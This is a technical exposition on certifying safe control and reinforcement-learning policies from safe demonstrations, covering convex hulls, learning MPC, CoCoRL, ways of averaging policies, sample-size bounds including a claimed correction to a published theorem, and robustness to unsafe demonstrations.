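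Long plans are difficult because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the set of possible disturbances has $l$ corners, the reachable set after $k$ steps has up to $l^k$. A square of disturbances has four corners, so three-step plans produce $1 + 4 + 16 = 21$ points for every visited state, and ten-step plans produce 349,525. Rosolia and colleagues used three-step plans on the system from the example, with disturbances of up to 0.1 and wider limits on the state. The certified set grew over 12 runs until it reached those limits. They then tried a controller that applies averaged inputs without planning. It reached the goal region in all 1,000 simulations from random starting points in the set. It took 5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 4.6 seconds for the planner, and its average cost was 80, compared with 77.1.

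This version requires more than recordings of safe demonstrations, because computing a reachable set requires knowing how the demonstrator would have responded to gusts that did not occur. The method suits a company that runs its own controller and can query it in any state. Using it with recordings of human drivers would also require a reliable model of how those drivers react.

*Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) avoids computing the reachable sets exactly by simulating the controller many times with random disturbances and approximating the sets from the simulated states. However, its invariance proof is for the exact sets. A finite number of simulations can miss the worst disturbances. The hull of the simulated states is then too small, and a disturbance may push the system out of it.

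### Nonlinear dynamics

For a nonlinear system $x' = f(x,u)$, the next state of an average is generally not the average of the next states. For example, a system with no inputs might move from state $(p,q)$ to $(0,\ p - p^2)$, under the constraint that $q$ stays between −0.1 and 0.1. A run that starts at $(1,0)$ moves to $(0,0)$ and rests there. The hull of this run is the segment between the two points, and every state on it satisfies the constraint. But the midpoint $(0.5,\ 0)$ moves to $(0,\ 0.25)$, which violates it. So even when the constraint is convex and the demonstration is safe and ends at rest, the hull can wrongly certify a state from which the system becomes unsafe.

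One solution is to use only the visited states instead of their hull. In a system without disturbances, these states are always control invariant because the controller can repeat the recorded input. This works for any dynamics, and even around obstacles, since the controller never relies on a state between two recorded ones. But a plan must end exactly on one of the stored points, and choosing which one makes planning a *mixed-integer* problem, in which some variables can take only discrete values. Such problems are much harder to solve. On the linear example with limits of ±4, the version that used only visited states took two hours to converge, while the version with the hull took 40 seconds.

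*Minimum Time Learning Model Predictive Control* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) reduces this burden for tasks where the aim is to reach a goal as quickly as possible. At each moment, its planner considers only stored states from which the system can reach the goal in the time the best earlier run would have left, and it can limit these to states from a few recent runs. In the paper's obstacle test, the planner solved a separate problem for each remaining state and took the best answer, so the computation still grows in proportion to the number of those states.

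The other solution is to keep the hull and prove the averaging step for particular nonlinear systems. The condition is that, for any average of states, some allowed input leads into the hull of those states' successors. Rosolia and Borrelli prove it for a vehicle whose acceleration weakens as it approaches its top speed. An input $a$ between −1 and 1 changes the velocity $v$ in proportion to $g(v)\,a$, with $g(v) = 1 - v^2/v_{\max}^2$. To reach the average of the successors, the vehicle needs the input

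$$a = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\, g(v_i)\, a_i}{g\left(\sum_i \lambda_i v_i\right)}$$

The function $g$ is concave, so its value at an average velocity is at least the average of its values at the individual velocities. The denominator is therefore large enough to keep $a$ between −1 and 1. Suppose the top speed is 2 and two recorded vehicles accelerate fully at speeds 0 and 1, where $g$ is 1 and 0.75. At their average speed of 0.5, $g$ is 0.9375, and the required input is $0.875/0.9375 \approx 0.93$. If $g$ were convex, the required input could exceed 1 and the proof would fail.

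For other systems, a weaker condition covers only averages of stored states with the inputs actually applied there. Rosolia and Borrelli call it hard to verify in general. For a simulated car on a curved road, they tested it on 100,000 random averages of four stored states, and it held every time. They conclude, with 99.9999% confidence, that it holds for at least 99.986% of averages drawn in the same way. This is good evidence, but a planner searches for the fastest route rather than picking states at random, and that route may pass through the rare states where the condition fails.

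### Which set safe demonstrations reveal

Qadri and colleagues showed that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish states that violate the constraint from states that make a violation unavoidable. They also studied which of these two sets is recovered by inverse constraint learning, which compares an expert's behaviour with that of a learner that pursues the same reward without the constraint. A classifier scores each state by how many times more often the learner visits it than the expert does. An expert never enters a state from which a violation is unavoidable, so all of these states receive an infinite score. The method therefore recovers the larger set, known in control theory as the *backward reachable tube*.

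Recovering exactly this set also requires the expert to visit every state outside it. The proof ensures this by rewarding the expert for behaving randomly, which Qadri and colleagues concede is difficult to guarantee in practice. They tested the result with about 200 demonstrations of a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle. The learned set resembled the tube they had computed separately, and they attribute the remaining errors to states the experts seldom visited. The tube was hardly larger than the obstacle for an agile car but much larger for a sluggish one.

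The hull's safety does not depend on such coverage. In a linear system with convex limits and no disturbances, the states from which a controller can avoid a violation form a convex set. If two states each have an input sequence that keeps the system safe forever, then any weighted average of the states also has one, which is the average of the two sequences with the same weights. Demonstrations that end at rest lie in this set, and so does their hull. With few demonstrations the hull is small, but it never includes a state from which a violation is unavoidable, like that of the car three metres from the wall.

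The hull's invariance, like the tube, depends on the system that produced the demonstrations, but the two transfer to other systems in opposite directions. A tube learned from a sluggish car is needlessly restrictive for an agile one, while a tube learned from a very agile car is close to the true constraint and remains useful for a sluggish car that plans far enough ahead. A hull recorded with weak inputs stays invariant if the motor becomes stronger, since all the averaged inputs are still allowed, but it may not if the motor becomes weaker. If the inputs in the example are limited to between −0.5 and 0.5, the system moves from $(1,-1)$ to position 0 with a velocity of −0.5 at best, but the hull contains no velocity below −⅓ at that position. Each state in the hull still satisfies the state limits, but an engineer would have to work out again which part of the hull the weaker system can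 stay in.

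## Proof for average costs: mixing demonstrated policies

A car that can no longer stop before a wall still satisfies a limit on its position until it hits the wall. Limits on cumulative cost avoid this problem because a policy's expected cost includes everything that happens later. A safe policy therefore needs no separate proof that the system can stay in the hull. However, one natural way of averaging two policies is unsafe, so it matters what "averaging" means.

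### Any policy in the hull meets every threshold

Let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ be safe demonstrated policies, and let $\pi$ be any policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs, $f(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i)$. Each cost is a weighted sum of features, so the earlier argument for linear limits applies:

$$J_j(\pi) = \phi_j \cdot f(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, \phi_j \cdot f(\pi_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, J_j(\pi_i) \le \xi_j$$

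This is the safety theorem of Lindner and colleagues. In the driving example, drivers A, B and C have hidden costs of 0.775, 0.375 and 0.775. The policy at $(0.9,\ 0.45)$ mixes their policies in proportions ½, ¼ and ¼, so it costs 0.675, below the threshold of 0.8. An observer who doesn't know the hidden weights cannot compute this cost, but can still be sure the policy meets the threshold.

The proof does not depend on the demonstrators' rewards or the number of constraints, and the new policy does not have to be built from the demonstrations. It can visit places no demonstrator visited, as long as its feature expectations lie in the hull. The theorem covers such a policy only because the features are assumed to capture everything that affects the costs.

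### Three ways to average policies

The simplest way to reach a point in the hull is a *mixture policy*, which picks demonstrated policy $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$ at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. Its feature expectations are the average of the demonstrated policies' feature expectations, weighted by $\lambda_i$. Abbeel and Ng used this construction and stressed that the draw happens once per trajectory, not at every step. They also noted that a mixture never needs more than $d+1$ policies, by Carathéodory's theorem.

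A mixture can be awkward to use, since the car behaves like a different driver on each trip. One can replace it with a single policy that has the averaged occupancy measure, which we can call the *merged policy*. Write $\mu_i(s)$ for the expected discounted number of visits of demonstrator $i$ to state $s$. The merged policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\, \mu_i(s,a)}{\sum_i \lambda_i\, \mu_i(s)} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\, \mu_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_i \lambda_i\, \mu_i(s)}$$

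The right-hand side averages the demonstrators' action probabilities, with weights that depend on how often each demonstrator visits the state. A demonstrator who never visits the state doesn't affect the merged policy there. If no demonstrator visits it, the merged policy doesn't either, so it can be assigned any action there.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a proof that this formula works, and credits the result to a textbook by Eitan Altman. For any policy, the expected visits to a state $s'$ are the probability $p_0(s')$ of starting there plus the discounted flow into it:

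$$\mu(s') = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The equation is linear, so the averaged measure $\bar\mu$ satisfies it too. Substituting $\bar\mu(s,a) = \bar\mu(s)\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)$ turns it into the equation for the state visits of $\bar\pi$. That equation has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, so $\bar\pi$ visits each state and takes each action exactly as often as the average requires.

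The flow equation holds even for policies with memory. The proof therefore still applies to a human driver who becomes more careful after a near miss, even though the merged policy depends only on the current state.

A third method is to average the action probabilities in every state with the same fixed weights $\lambda_i$. This looks almost identical to the formula above, but it is unsafe. Suppose that a road forks, and that accelerating on the left branch causes a crash. Driver A goes left and then brakes. Driver B goes right, and would accelerate on the left branch if B were ever there. Neither driver ever crashes. With weights of ½ each, the three methods give:

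| Policy | At the fork | On the left branch | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture policy | Follows A or B, each with probability ½ | Brakes, because only A goes there | None |
| Merged policy | Left or right, each with probability ½ | Brakes, because only A's visits count | None |
| State-by-state average | Left or right, each with probability ½ | Brakes or accelerates, each with probability ½ | 25% |

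The state-by-state average goes left in half of the episodes and accelerates in half of those. It combines A's choice of the left road with B's rule of accelerating on that road, which was harmless only because B never went left. Checking recordings of B would not reveal the danger, because they never show B on the left road.

This is because costs are linear in the occupancy measure but not in the action probabilities. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) makes the same observation about value functions, and averages occupancy measures to turn a mixture into one policy. The state-by-state average matches the merged policy when all the demonstrators have the same state visit frequencies, because those frequencies then cancel.

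State-by-state averages are also hard to optimise. In *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in MDPs*, Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that finding the best policy in the convex hull of a set of policies already known to be reasonably good or safe is NP-hard. Their efficient algorithm finds a policy nearly as good as the best one in the hull if the occupancy measures of the known policies overlap substantially. The same search over mixture policies would be trivial, because the expected reward of a mixture is the average of its members' rewards and so cannot exceed that of its best member.

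### Expected cost and single episodes

CoCoRL certifies only a policy's *expected* cost, and a single episode can cost more. Mixture and merged policies have the same expected costs, but their individual episodes can differ greatly. Suppose that every trip passes two junctions. Driver A cuts in at the first and waits at the second, while B does the opposite. An equal mixture of A and B cuts in exactly once on every trip. If the state keeps no record of what happened earlier, the merged policy cuts in with probability ½ at each junction independently, so it cuts in twice on a quarter of trips and not at all on another quarter. Both policies cut in with probability ½ at each junction, so no limit on average cost can distinguish them. But if accidents happen only when a driver cuts in twice on one trip, the merged policy can cause them even though A, B and their mixture never do.

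The mixture policy has a stronger guarantee than the theorem requires. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) notes that drawing one policy at random and executing it averages the policies' expectations of any statistic. This applies to the probability of an event, which is the expectation of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If each driver has at most a 1% chance of a crash per trip, so does any mixture of them. A different policy with the same feature expectations could have a higher chance of a crash.

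The exception is a limit of zero on a cost that cannot be negative, which the hull can guarantee. Suppose one feature is 1 when the car crashes and 0 otherwise, and the demonstrated policies never crash. Every point in the hull then has a crash coordinate of zero, so every certified policy crashes with probability zero. This requires the demonstrators' true crash probability to be zero, which a finite set of crash-free recordings cannot prove.

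### From the hull to a new policy

On a new task, a program can usually do better than imitate a mixture of earlier drivers, so CoCoRL searches for the best policy anywhere in the hull. It computes the feature expectations of each demonstration, or estimates them from recorded trajectories. It then passes these points to Quickhull, a standard algorithm that starts with a small hull and repeatedly extends it to include points still outside. Quickhull returns the hull's facets, each as an inequality $a \cdot x \le b$.

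Each facet becomes a new cost function $\hat c(s,a) = a \cdot f(s,a)$ with threshold $b$. The triangle in the driving example gives three:

| Facet | New cost of a state and action | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at least 0.5 | Minus the speed feature | −0.5 |
| Closeness at least 0.25 | Minus the closeness feature | −0.25 |
| Sum at most 1.55 | Speed feature plus closeness feature | 1.55 |

A policy meets all three thresholds exactly when its feature expectations lie in the triangle. The true problem has only one hidden constraint, but the learner doesn't need to recover it. With these constraints and a reward for the new task, the learner has an ordinary CMDP that any existing CMDP method can solve. If the hull contains an optimal policy for the true problem, the solution is also optimal for that problem.

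With finitely many states and actions and known dynamics, the last step is a linear program. The unknowns are the entries $\mu(s,a)$ of the occupancy measure, which must be nonnegative and satisfy every facet inequality and the flow equation for every state. The objective is $\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, where $r$ is the new reward. As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains, the flow equations describe exactly the occupancy measures that some policy can achieve, so the solver's answer always corresponds to a policy. Dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by $\mu(s)$ recovers that policy. General-purpose solvers become slow on large problems, according to Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024). Their paper, *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, develops a specialised method for convex constraints and known dynamics.

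The number of facets can grow quickly with the number of features. In a linear program, one can describe the same hull without facets by treating the weights $\lambda_i$ as extra unknowns, one per demonstration, and requiring the policy's feature expectations to equal $\sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i)$.

#### Demonstrations that span too few dimensions

Quickhull needs points that span all $d$ dimensions. With $d$ demonstrations or fewer, the hull is flat, like a triangle in three-dimensional space. Lindner and colleagues write out the inequalities directly for one or two demonstrations. With three or more, they use a *singular value decomposition* to find the directions that the demonstrations span. They then project the points onto those directions, run Quickhull, and map the facets back to the original space. In the remaining directions, a certified policy must have the same coordinates as the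 demonstrations.

Their written procedure takes the number of dimensions from the rank of the matrix of feature expectations, which can be too high when the hull is flat. The points $(0.2,\ 0)$, $(0.1,\ 0.1)$ and $(0,\ 0.2)$ lie on one line, but their matrix has rank 2 because the line does not pass through the origin. Occupancy measures always lie in a hyperplane that does not pass through the origin, since their entries add up to the same positive total. Counting too many dimensions can stop the computation but cannot make the hull unsafe. Subtracting one demonstration from all the others before the decomposition solves the problem.

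A search procedure will almost never satisfy an exact equality, so Lindner and colleagues allow a small deviation $\varepsilon$ in each of the remaining directions. This weakens the certificate, because a policy may lie slightly outside the hull and its cost may exceed the threshold by up to $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute cost weights in those directions. This matters most for features like the crash indicator. If no demonstrator ever crashes, the hull is flat in that direction, and the deviation allows an expected number of crashes slightly above zero instead of exactly zero.

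#### Leaving out redundant demonstrations

Demonstrations that lie close together produce many tiny facets, which slow the solver and cause numerical errors. CoCoRL therefore builds the hull from a subset of the demonstrations. It starts with a random one and repeatedly adds the one farthest from the current hull, until all the rest are closer than a chosen distance. It computes each distance by solving a small *quadratic program* that finds the nearest point of the hull.

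Starting from driver A, the procedure would first add C, which is about 1.13 away, and then B, which is about 0.57 from the segment between A and C. With a stopping distance of 0.05, it would not add a fourth driver at $(0.48,\ 0.25)$, who is 0.02 from B.

This selection cannot make the certified set unsafe, because the hull of some of the demonstrations lies inside the hull of all of them. The smaller hull also stays close to the full one. If every omitted demonstration is within 0.05 of the smaller hull, so is every point in the full hull, because each point is a weighted average of demonstrations.

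### New rewards and new dynamics

Since the hull doesn't depend on anyone's reward, the same facets apply to any new task. They also apply if the dynamics change, provided the features, cost weights and thresholds stay the same. The safety theorem shows that every point $x$ in the hull satisfies $\phi_j \cdot x \le \xi_j$, whichever policy and environment produced it. So if a policy's feature expectations in the new environment lie in the old hull, the policy meets the thresholds in that environment.

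The demonstrated policies themselves have no such guarantee. Suppose traffic gets heavier, so the car is always close behind another at the second step of the trip instead of half the time. If driver A still drives fast on a clear road and slowly behind a car, A's feature expectations move from $(1.3,\ 0.25)$ to $(1.2,\ 0.5)$. The hidden cost rises from 0.775 to 0.85, which exceeds the limit of 0.8. A program that merely imitated A would now be unsafe. The learned facet "sum at most 1.55" excludes this policy, because its sum is now 1.7.

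If the car instead goes fast on a clear road only 70% of the time and slow otherwise, its feature expectations are $(1.05,\ 0.5)$. That point lies on the facet, and the hidden cost is back at 0.775. The learner can find this policy without any demonstration in heavy traffic.

However, the learner must know how the new traffic behaves. Computing a policy's feature expectations requires a model or trial runs, and trial runs in the real environment could be unsafe. There may also be no policy in the new environment whose feature expectations lie in the hull, and then the learner cannot certify any policy there. The guarantee also no longer holds if the rule itself changes, for example if wet roads require a larger gap between cars and the threshold for closeness falls.

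### Older results on the set of achievable policies

The geometry behind CoCoRL predates it by decades. In *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) studied how often a policy visits each state and takes each action in the long run. They credit Cyrus Derman, and later Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg, with the finite case, in which long-run average costs are linear in these frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a convex set whose corners correspond to *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Altman and Shwartz extended these results to countably many states, under conditions that keep the system from drifting away.

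Without such conditions, linearity can fail. In one of their counterexamples, the system always moves from state $x$ to state $x+1$ and incurs a cost of 1 at each step. It visits each state only once, so every long-run frequency is zero, and multiplying costs by frequencies gives an average cost of 0 instead of 1.

Discounted visits do not vanish in this way, since early steps keep their weight. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states that for any policy in a discounted problem, there is a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same occupancy measure, even with very general continuous states. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of discounted occupancy measures for finite problems as a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners.

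Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, used linear programming to find the best policy when the costs and thresholds are known. Abbeel and Ng studied a problem without constraints, in which one expert has an unknown linear reward and the goal is a policy that earns about as much. Their algorithm generates policies until some mixture of them has feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Because the reward is linear in the features, the mixture's reward is also close to the expert's. Lindner and colleagues apply the same linearity to unknown costs. This lets a policy differ greatly from every demonstrator, because only its feature expectations have to lie in the convex hull of theirs.

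### Why an inferred reward cannot replace the constraints

Abbeel and Ng's problem is one of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. A reward inferred from safe drivers may not penalise dangerous driving enough to make separate constraints unnecessary, as Lindner and colleagues prove using a problem with one state and two actions.

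Only the first step counts ($\gamma = 0$). One cost function assigns a cost of 1 to action 1, the other assigns a cost of 1 to action 2, and both thresholds are ½. The only safe policy takes each action with probability ½. This policy is optimal under an inferred reward only if both actions have the same reward. But then always taking action 1 is also optimal, and its expected cost under the first cost function is 1, twice the threshold.

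The example works because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained problem may require randomness. If CoCoRL receives the same single demonstration, with one feature for each action, it certifies only the point $(½,\ ½)$.

The objection is fairly weak for pure imitation, because the proof shows only that some optimal policies are unsafe, and a planner may not pick one of them. Maximum entropy methods, which spread their choices over equally good actions, would choose the safe policy in this example. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would also come close to it, because it matches the demonstrator's feature expectations. The objection becomes serious when someone adds a reward for a new task. If that reward is even slightly higher for action 2, always taking action 2 becomes the only optimal policy, and it is unsafe.

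Another approach infers one penalty that all the demonstrators share and applies it to each new reward. Lindner and colleagues show that this penalty may not exist, even if the demonstrators' rewards are known. In the same problem, suppose one demonstrator values both actions equally and another values action 2 at 1 more than action 1. To be safe, both must choose each action with probability 1/2. This is optimal for the first demonstrator only if the penalty is the same for both actions, and for the second only if it is 1 higher for action 2, so no single penalty works for both demonstrators.

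*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* has a two-state example in which many policies are safe and a penalty still fails. With illustrative numbers, suppose each episode lasts one step and starts in the left state with probability 0.75 and in the right state otherwise. The agent must maximize a main reward while keeping the average of a second reward at or above zero. Starting in the right state gives 1 on both rewards. From the left state, staying gives 0 on both, and moving gives 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. The best safe policy moves in one third of the episodes that start on the left.

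If the constraint is replaced with a combined reward, the main reward plus $w$ times the second, no weight $w$ makes the correct policy the only optimum. Moving is then worth $1 - w$. If $w$ is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the constraint. If $w$ is above 1, it never moves and gives up reward unnecessarily. If $w$ is exactly 1, every policy is optimal, including the unsafe ones.

### Convex constraints that are not linear

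So far each constraint has capped a weighted sum of feature expectations. The hull theorem requires only that the set of safe feature expectations be convex, so its boundary may also be curved. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) studies this more general problem, in which a designer specifies a convex target set and the algorithm must find a mixture policy whose expected measurements lie in it.

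Their example is a rover that crosses a grid with rocks. The discounted probability of hitting a rock must be at most 0.2, which is a linear limit. To make the rover explore, the designer also requires the vector of its visit probabilities to lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.12 from a uniform distribution over part of the grid. The points that satisfy this requirement form a ball, which is convex but has no flat faces.

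Averages preserve such a constraint because the distance from an average to a fixed point is at most the average of the distances. Suppose there are two regions, and one policy splits its visits between them 58% to 42% while another splits them 42% to 58%. Each is about 0.113 from the even split, and their equal mixture matches it exactly. A learner who saw only these two policies could certify the mixture without knowing that the rule concerned exploration. As with costs, the guarantee applies only to averages. An equal mixture of a policy that visits only one region and a policy that visits only the other has an even split, although no single episode visits both.

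Miryoosefi and colleagues treat the problem as a repeated game. In each round, one player chooses a direction in which the current policies miss the target set, and the other uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that does well in that direction. The final policy picks one of these policies at random for each episode. Its distance from the target set shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, apart from errors in learning and measurement. In the rover test, the method met the safety limit after about 8,000 steps of experience, roughly as many as an earlier method that could not enforce the exploration rule.

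Here the designer knows the target set in advance, whereas CoCoRL has to infer one. The two methods can be combined because a hull of demonstrations is itself a convex target set. The game only requires finding the nearest point of the set, which for a hull is the quadratic program that CoCoRL already solves when it selects demonstrations. The resulting mixture could end up slightly outside the hull, so a cautious engineer would aim for a slightly smaller set. The mixture could also include unsafe policies even if its average is safe, which cannot happen when mixing the policies of safe demonstrators.

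## Guarantees when demonstrations are measured with error or include unsafe ones

The proofs so far use the exact feature expectations of each demonstrated policy. In practice, an engineer has only recorded trips and estimates the expectations by averaging over them. If a driver met unusual traffic during the recordings, the estimate for that driver will be inaccurate, and the hull of the estimated points can extend outside the true safe set.

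### How many trips are enough

Suppose the engineer records $N$ independent trips by each of $k$ demonstrators. Let $\hat f(\pi_i)$ be the average of the discounted feature sums over demonstrator $i$'s trips, and let $\hat J_j(\pi_i) = \phi_j \cdot \hat f(\pi_i)$ be the estimate of the $j$-th cost. A policy is *ε-safe* if each of its $n$ costs is at most $\varepsilon$ above its threshold.

If a policy $\pi$ has feature expectations in the estimated hull, its cost is a weighted average of the demonstrators' estimated costs, $J_j(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i \hat J_j(\pi_i)$, so it can exceed $\xi_j + \varepsilon$ only if at least one of those estimates does. The demonstrators are safe, so their true costs are at most $\xi_j$, and any such estimate must be too high by more than $\varepsilon$.

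*Hoeffding's inequality* limits the probability of such an error. If $N$ independent numbers each lie in an interval of length $L$, their average exceeds its expectation by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $\exp(-2N\varepsilon^2/L^2)$. A cost between 0 and 1 at every step adds up to at most $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$P\left[\hat J_j(\pi_i) - J_j(\pi_i) \ge \varepsilon\right] \le \exp\left(-2N\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\right)$$

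There are $nk$ pairs of a constraint and a demonstrator. The probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the *union bound*), which is $nk$ times the right-hand side. To keep this below $\delta$, the engineer needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in the estimated hull is then ε-safe. This includes any policy a planner picks after seeing the data, because the argument concerns only the $k$ estimated points.

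The learner doesn't know the number of constraints, $n$, but can use a high estimate because the required number of trips grows slowly with $n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 200 demonstrators, each demonstrator must provide 1,937 trips for four constraints and 3,318 for 4,000.

Few people will repeat a drive 1,937 times, and with one trip per driver the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of 22, which is uninformative because a trip's cost cannot exceed 10. The engineer could pool drivers. Picking one of 1,937 safe drivers at random is a mixture policy and therefore safe. One trip from each driver estimates this policy's costs just as accurately, since Hoeffding's inequality does not require the numbers to have the same distribution. The engineer has to form the groups before looking at the trips. Pooling also makes the hull smaller, because averaging pulls the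 points together.

### An error in the published bound

Theorem 5 of Lindner and colleagues gives a different number of trips, $d\log(nk/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma))$. It contains the number of features $d$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ is not squared.

Lindner and colleagues' proof uses *McDiarmid's inequality*, a generalisation of Hoeffding's. If replacing trip $t$ changes an estimate by at most $c_t$, the probability of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\exp(-2\varepsilon^2/\sum_t c_t^2)$. They set $c_t = d/(N(1-\gamma))$ for each of the $N$ trips. The sum of squares is then $d^2/(N(1-\gamma)^2)$, but they use the unsquared $d/(N(1-\gamma))$ instead.

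Squaring it gives $d^2\log(nk/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2)$, which is about 31,000 trips for four features and the values above, far more than necessary. Costs per step lie between 0 and 1, so replacing one trip changes the estimated cost by at most $1/(N(1-\gamma))$, however many features there are. With this bound, McDiarmid's inequality gives the same 1,937 trips as Hoeffding's.

| Discount factor | Features | Trips by the published formula | Trips by the derivation above |
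|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 775 | 1,937 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 3,873 | 1,937 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 7,745 | 193,607 |

The published number is too small whenever $d(1-\gamma)$ is less than 1, so the problem is worst for long horizons and few features.

A simple case shows that 775 trips can be too few. Suppose each of the 200 demonstrators tosses a fair coin at the start of every trip to choose between a road with a cost of 1 per step and a road with no cost. A trip's total cost is either 10 or 0, so each demonstrator's expected cost is 5, and with a threshold of 5 they are all safe. With 775 trips each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one demonstrator's average exceeds 5.5, whereas the theorem's bound is 5%. A planner rewarded for using the costly road would aim for that overestimated average. With 1,937 trips each, the chance is about 0.1%.

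The correction changes how much data the method needs, but with enough trips the estimated hull still becomes as safe as desired. This holds only for random errors. More trips will not correct an error shared by all the measurements, such as every speedometer reading 5% high.

### The guaranteed hull

An ε-safe policy may still break a limit by up to $\varepsilon$. To avoid this, the engineer can draw a *confidence region* around each estimate, large enough to contain the true point with high probability. Sember (2011), in *Guarantees concerning geometric objects with imprecise points*, studied hulls of points in the plane when each point is known only to lie in a given region. The *guaranteed hull* is the set of points that lie in the hull no matter where the true points are within their regions. If each region contains its true point, the guaranteed hull lies inside the true hull, and no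 policy in it breaks any limit.

Boxes are the simplest regions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each feature in both directions gives boxes that extend

$$w = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2dk/\delta)}{2N}}$$

to either side of the estimate, and all $k$ boxes contain their true points with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of constraints does not appear in this formula.

If the estimates for drivers A, B and C match their points in the earlier example, the guaranteed hull is the triangle where speed is at least $0.5+w$, closeness is at least $0.25+w$, and their sum is at most $1.55-2w$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 4,385 recorded trips per driver give $w = 0.05$, and the guaranteed hull keeps 56% of the area of triangle ABC. With 1,097 trips per driver, $w$ is 0.1 and only 25% remains. With 274 or fewer, the guaranteed hull is empty.

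It can also be empty for reasons that more trips do not fix. The hull of two demonstrators in the plane is a segment, and shifting both points slightly sideways gives a segment that does not meet the original. The same happens in $d$ dimensions with $d$ demonstrators or fewer, if the boxes have some width in every direction. A feature for crashes can make the set empty with any number of demonstrators. If no recorded trip includes a crash, the true crash coordinates could all be zero or all be slightly above zero, and no point lies in both of the resulting hulls.

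High dimensions make the guaranteed hull slow to compute with as well as small, and Lindner and colleagues discuss both drawbacks in an appendix. A point $z$ is outside the hull exactly when there is a direction $a$ in which every box has a corner that falls short of $z$. Which corner falls furthest short depends on the signs of the entries of $a$, so the test takes one linear program for each pattern of signs. That makes 16 programs with four features and 1,048,576 with 20.

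A much less demanding method works if no cost falls when a feature rises. The lowest corner of each box is then at least as safe as the true point, so the hull of these corners and everything below it form a nonempty set that is exactly safe. In the example with $w = 0.1$, this set includes policies with a sum of up to 1.35, provided that speed is at most 1.2 and closeness at most 0.95.

### What one unsafe demonstration does

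Accurate measurements do not help if some of the demonstrations are unsafe. Lindner and colleagues name the need for safe demonstrations as a main limitation of CoCoRL. Other methods share this limitation, including the one Papadopoulos and Vouros present in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, which also starts from trajectories that perform a task safely.

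If a reckless driver D joins A, B and C and follows the unsafe policy at $(1.3,\ 1.05)$ from the earlier example, the hull becomes a square with twice the area of the original triangle. The true limit on speed plus closeness is 1.6, so the corner of the square beyond that line, which is 44% of its area, is unsafe. D is a quarter of the data here, but D would stay in the hull even with a thousand more safe drivers.

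If the true safe set is convex, an unsafe demonstration lies outside the hull of the safe ones, so including it always enlarges the hull. The learner cannot identify it by its position at the edge, because demonstrations from a safe driver who goes unusually fast lie there too. Those safe demonstrations make the hull large enough to be useful.

### Certifying only deep points

The learner can still certify some points as safe when at most $m$ of the $k$ demonstrations are unsafe and nobody knows which. A *half-space* is everything on one side of a hyperplane, including the hyperplane. The *Tukey depth* of a point is the smallest number of demonstrations in any half-space that contains the point. Every point with Tukey depth at least $m+1$ is safe.

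To prove this, suppose that such a point $z$ were outside the hull of the safe demonstrations. Some hyperplane would then separate $z$ from that hull, and the parallel hyperplane through $z$ would bound a half-space that contains $z$ but no safe demonstration. This half-space would contain at most $m$ demonstrations, all of them unsafe, which contradicts the fact that every half-space containing $z$ has at least $m+1$. Hence $z$ lies in the hull of the safe demonstrations, and it is safe because the safe set is convex.

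*How to Find a Point in the Convex Hull Privately* (2020) explains that the Tukey depth of a point is also the number of demonstrations one must delete before the point falls outside the hull of the rest. A point of depth $m+1$ therefore stays inside the hull no matter which $m$ demonstrations are deleted, so the certified set is the intersection of the hulls of all groups of $k-m$ demonstrations. No larger set can be certified without further assumptions. If deleting some $m$ demonstrations leaves $z$ outside the hull of the rest, $z$ may be unsafe, because the remaining demonstrations could be the only trustworthy ones and their hull could be the entire true safe set.

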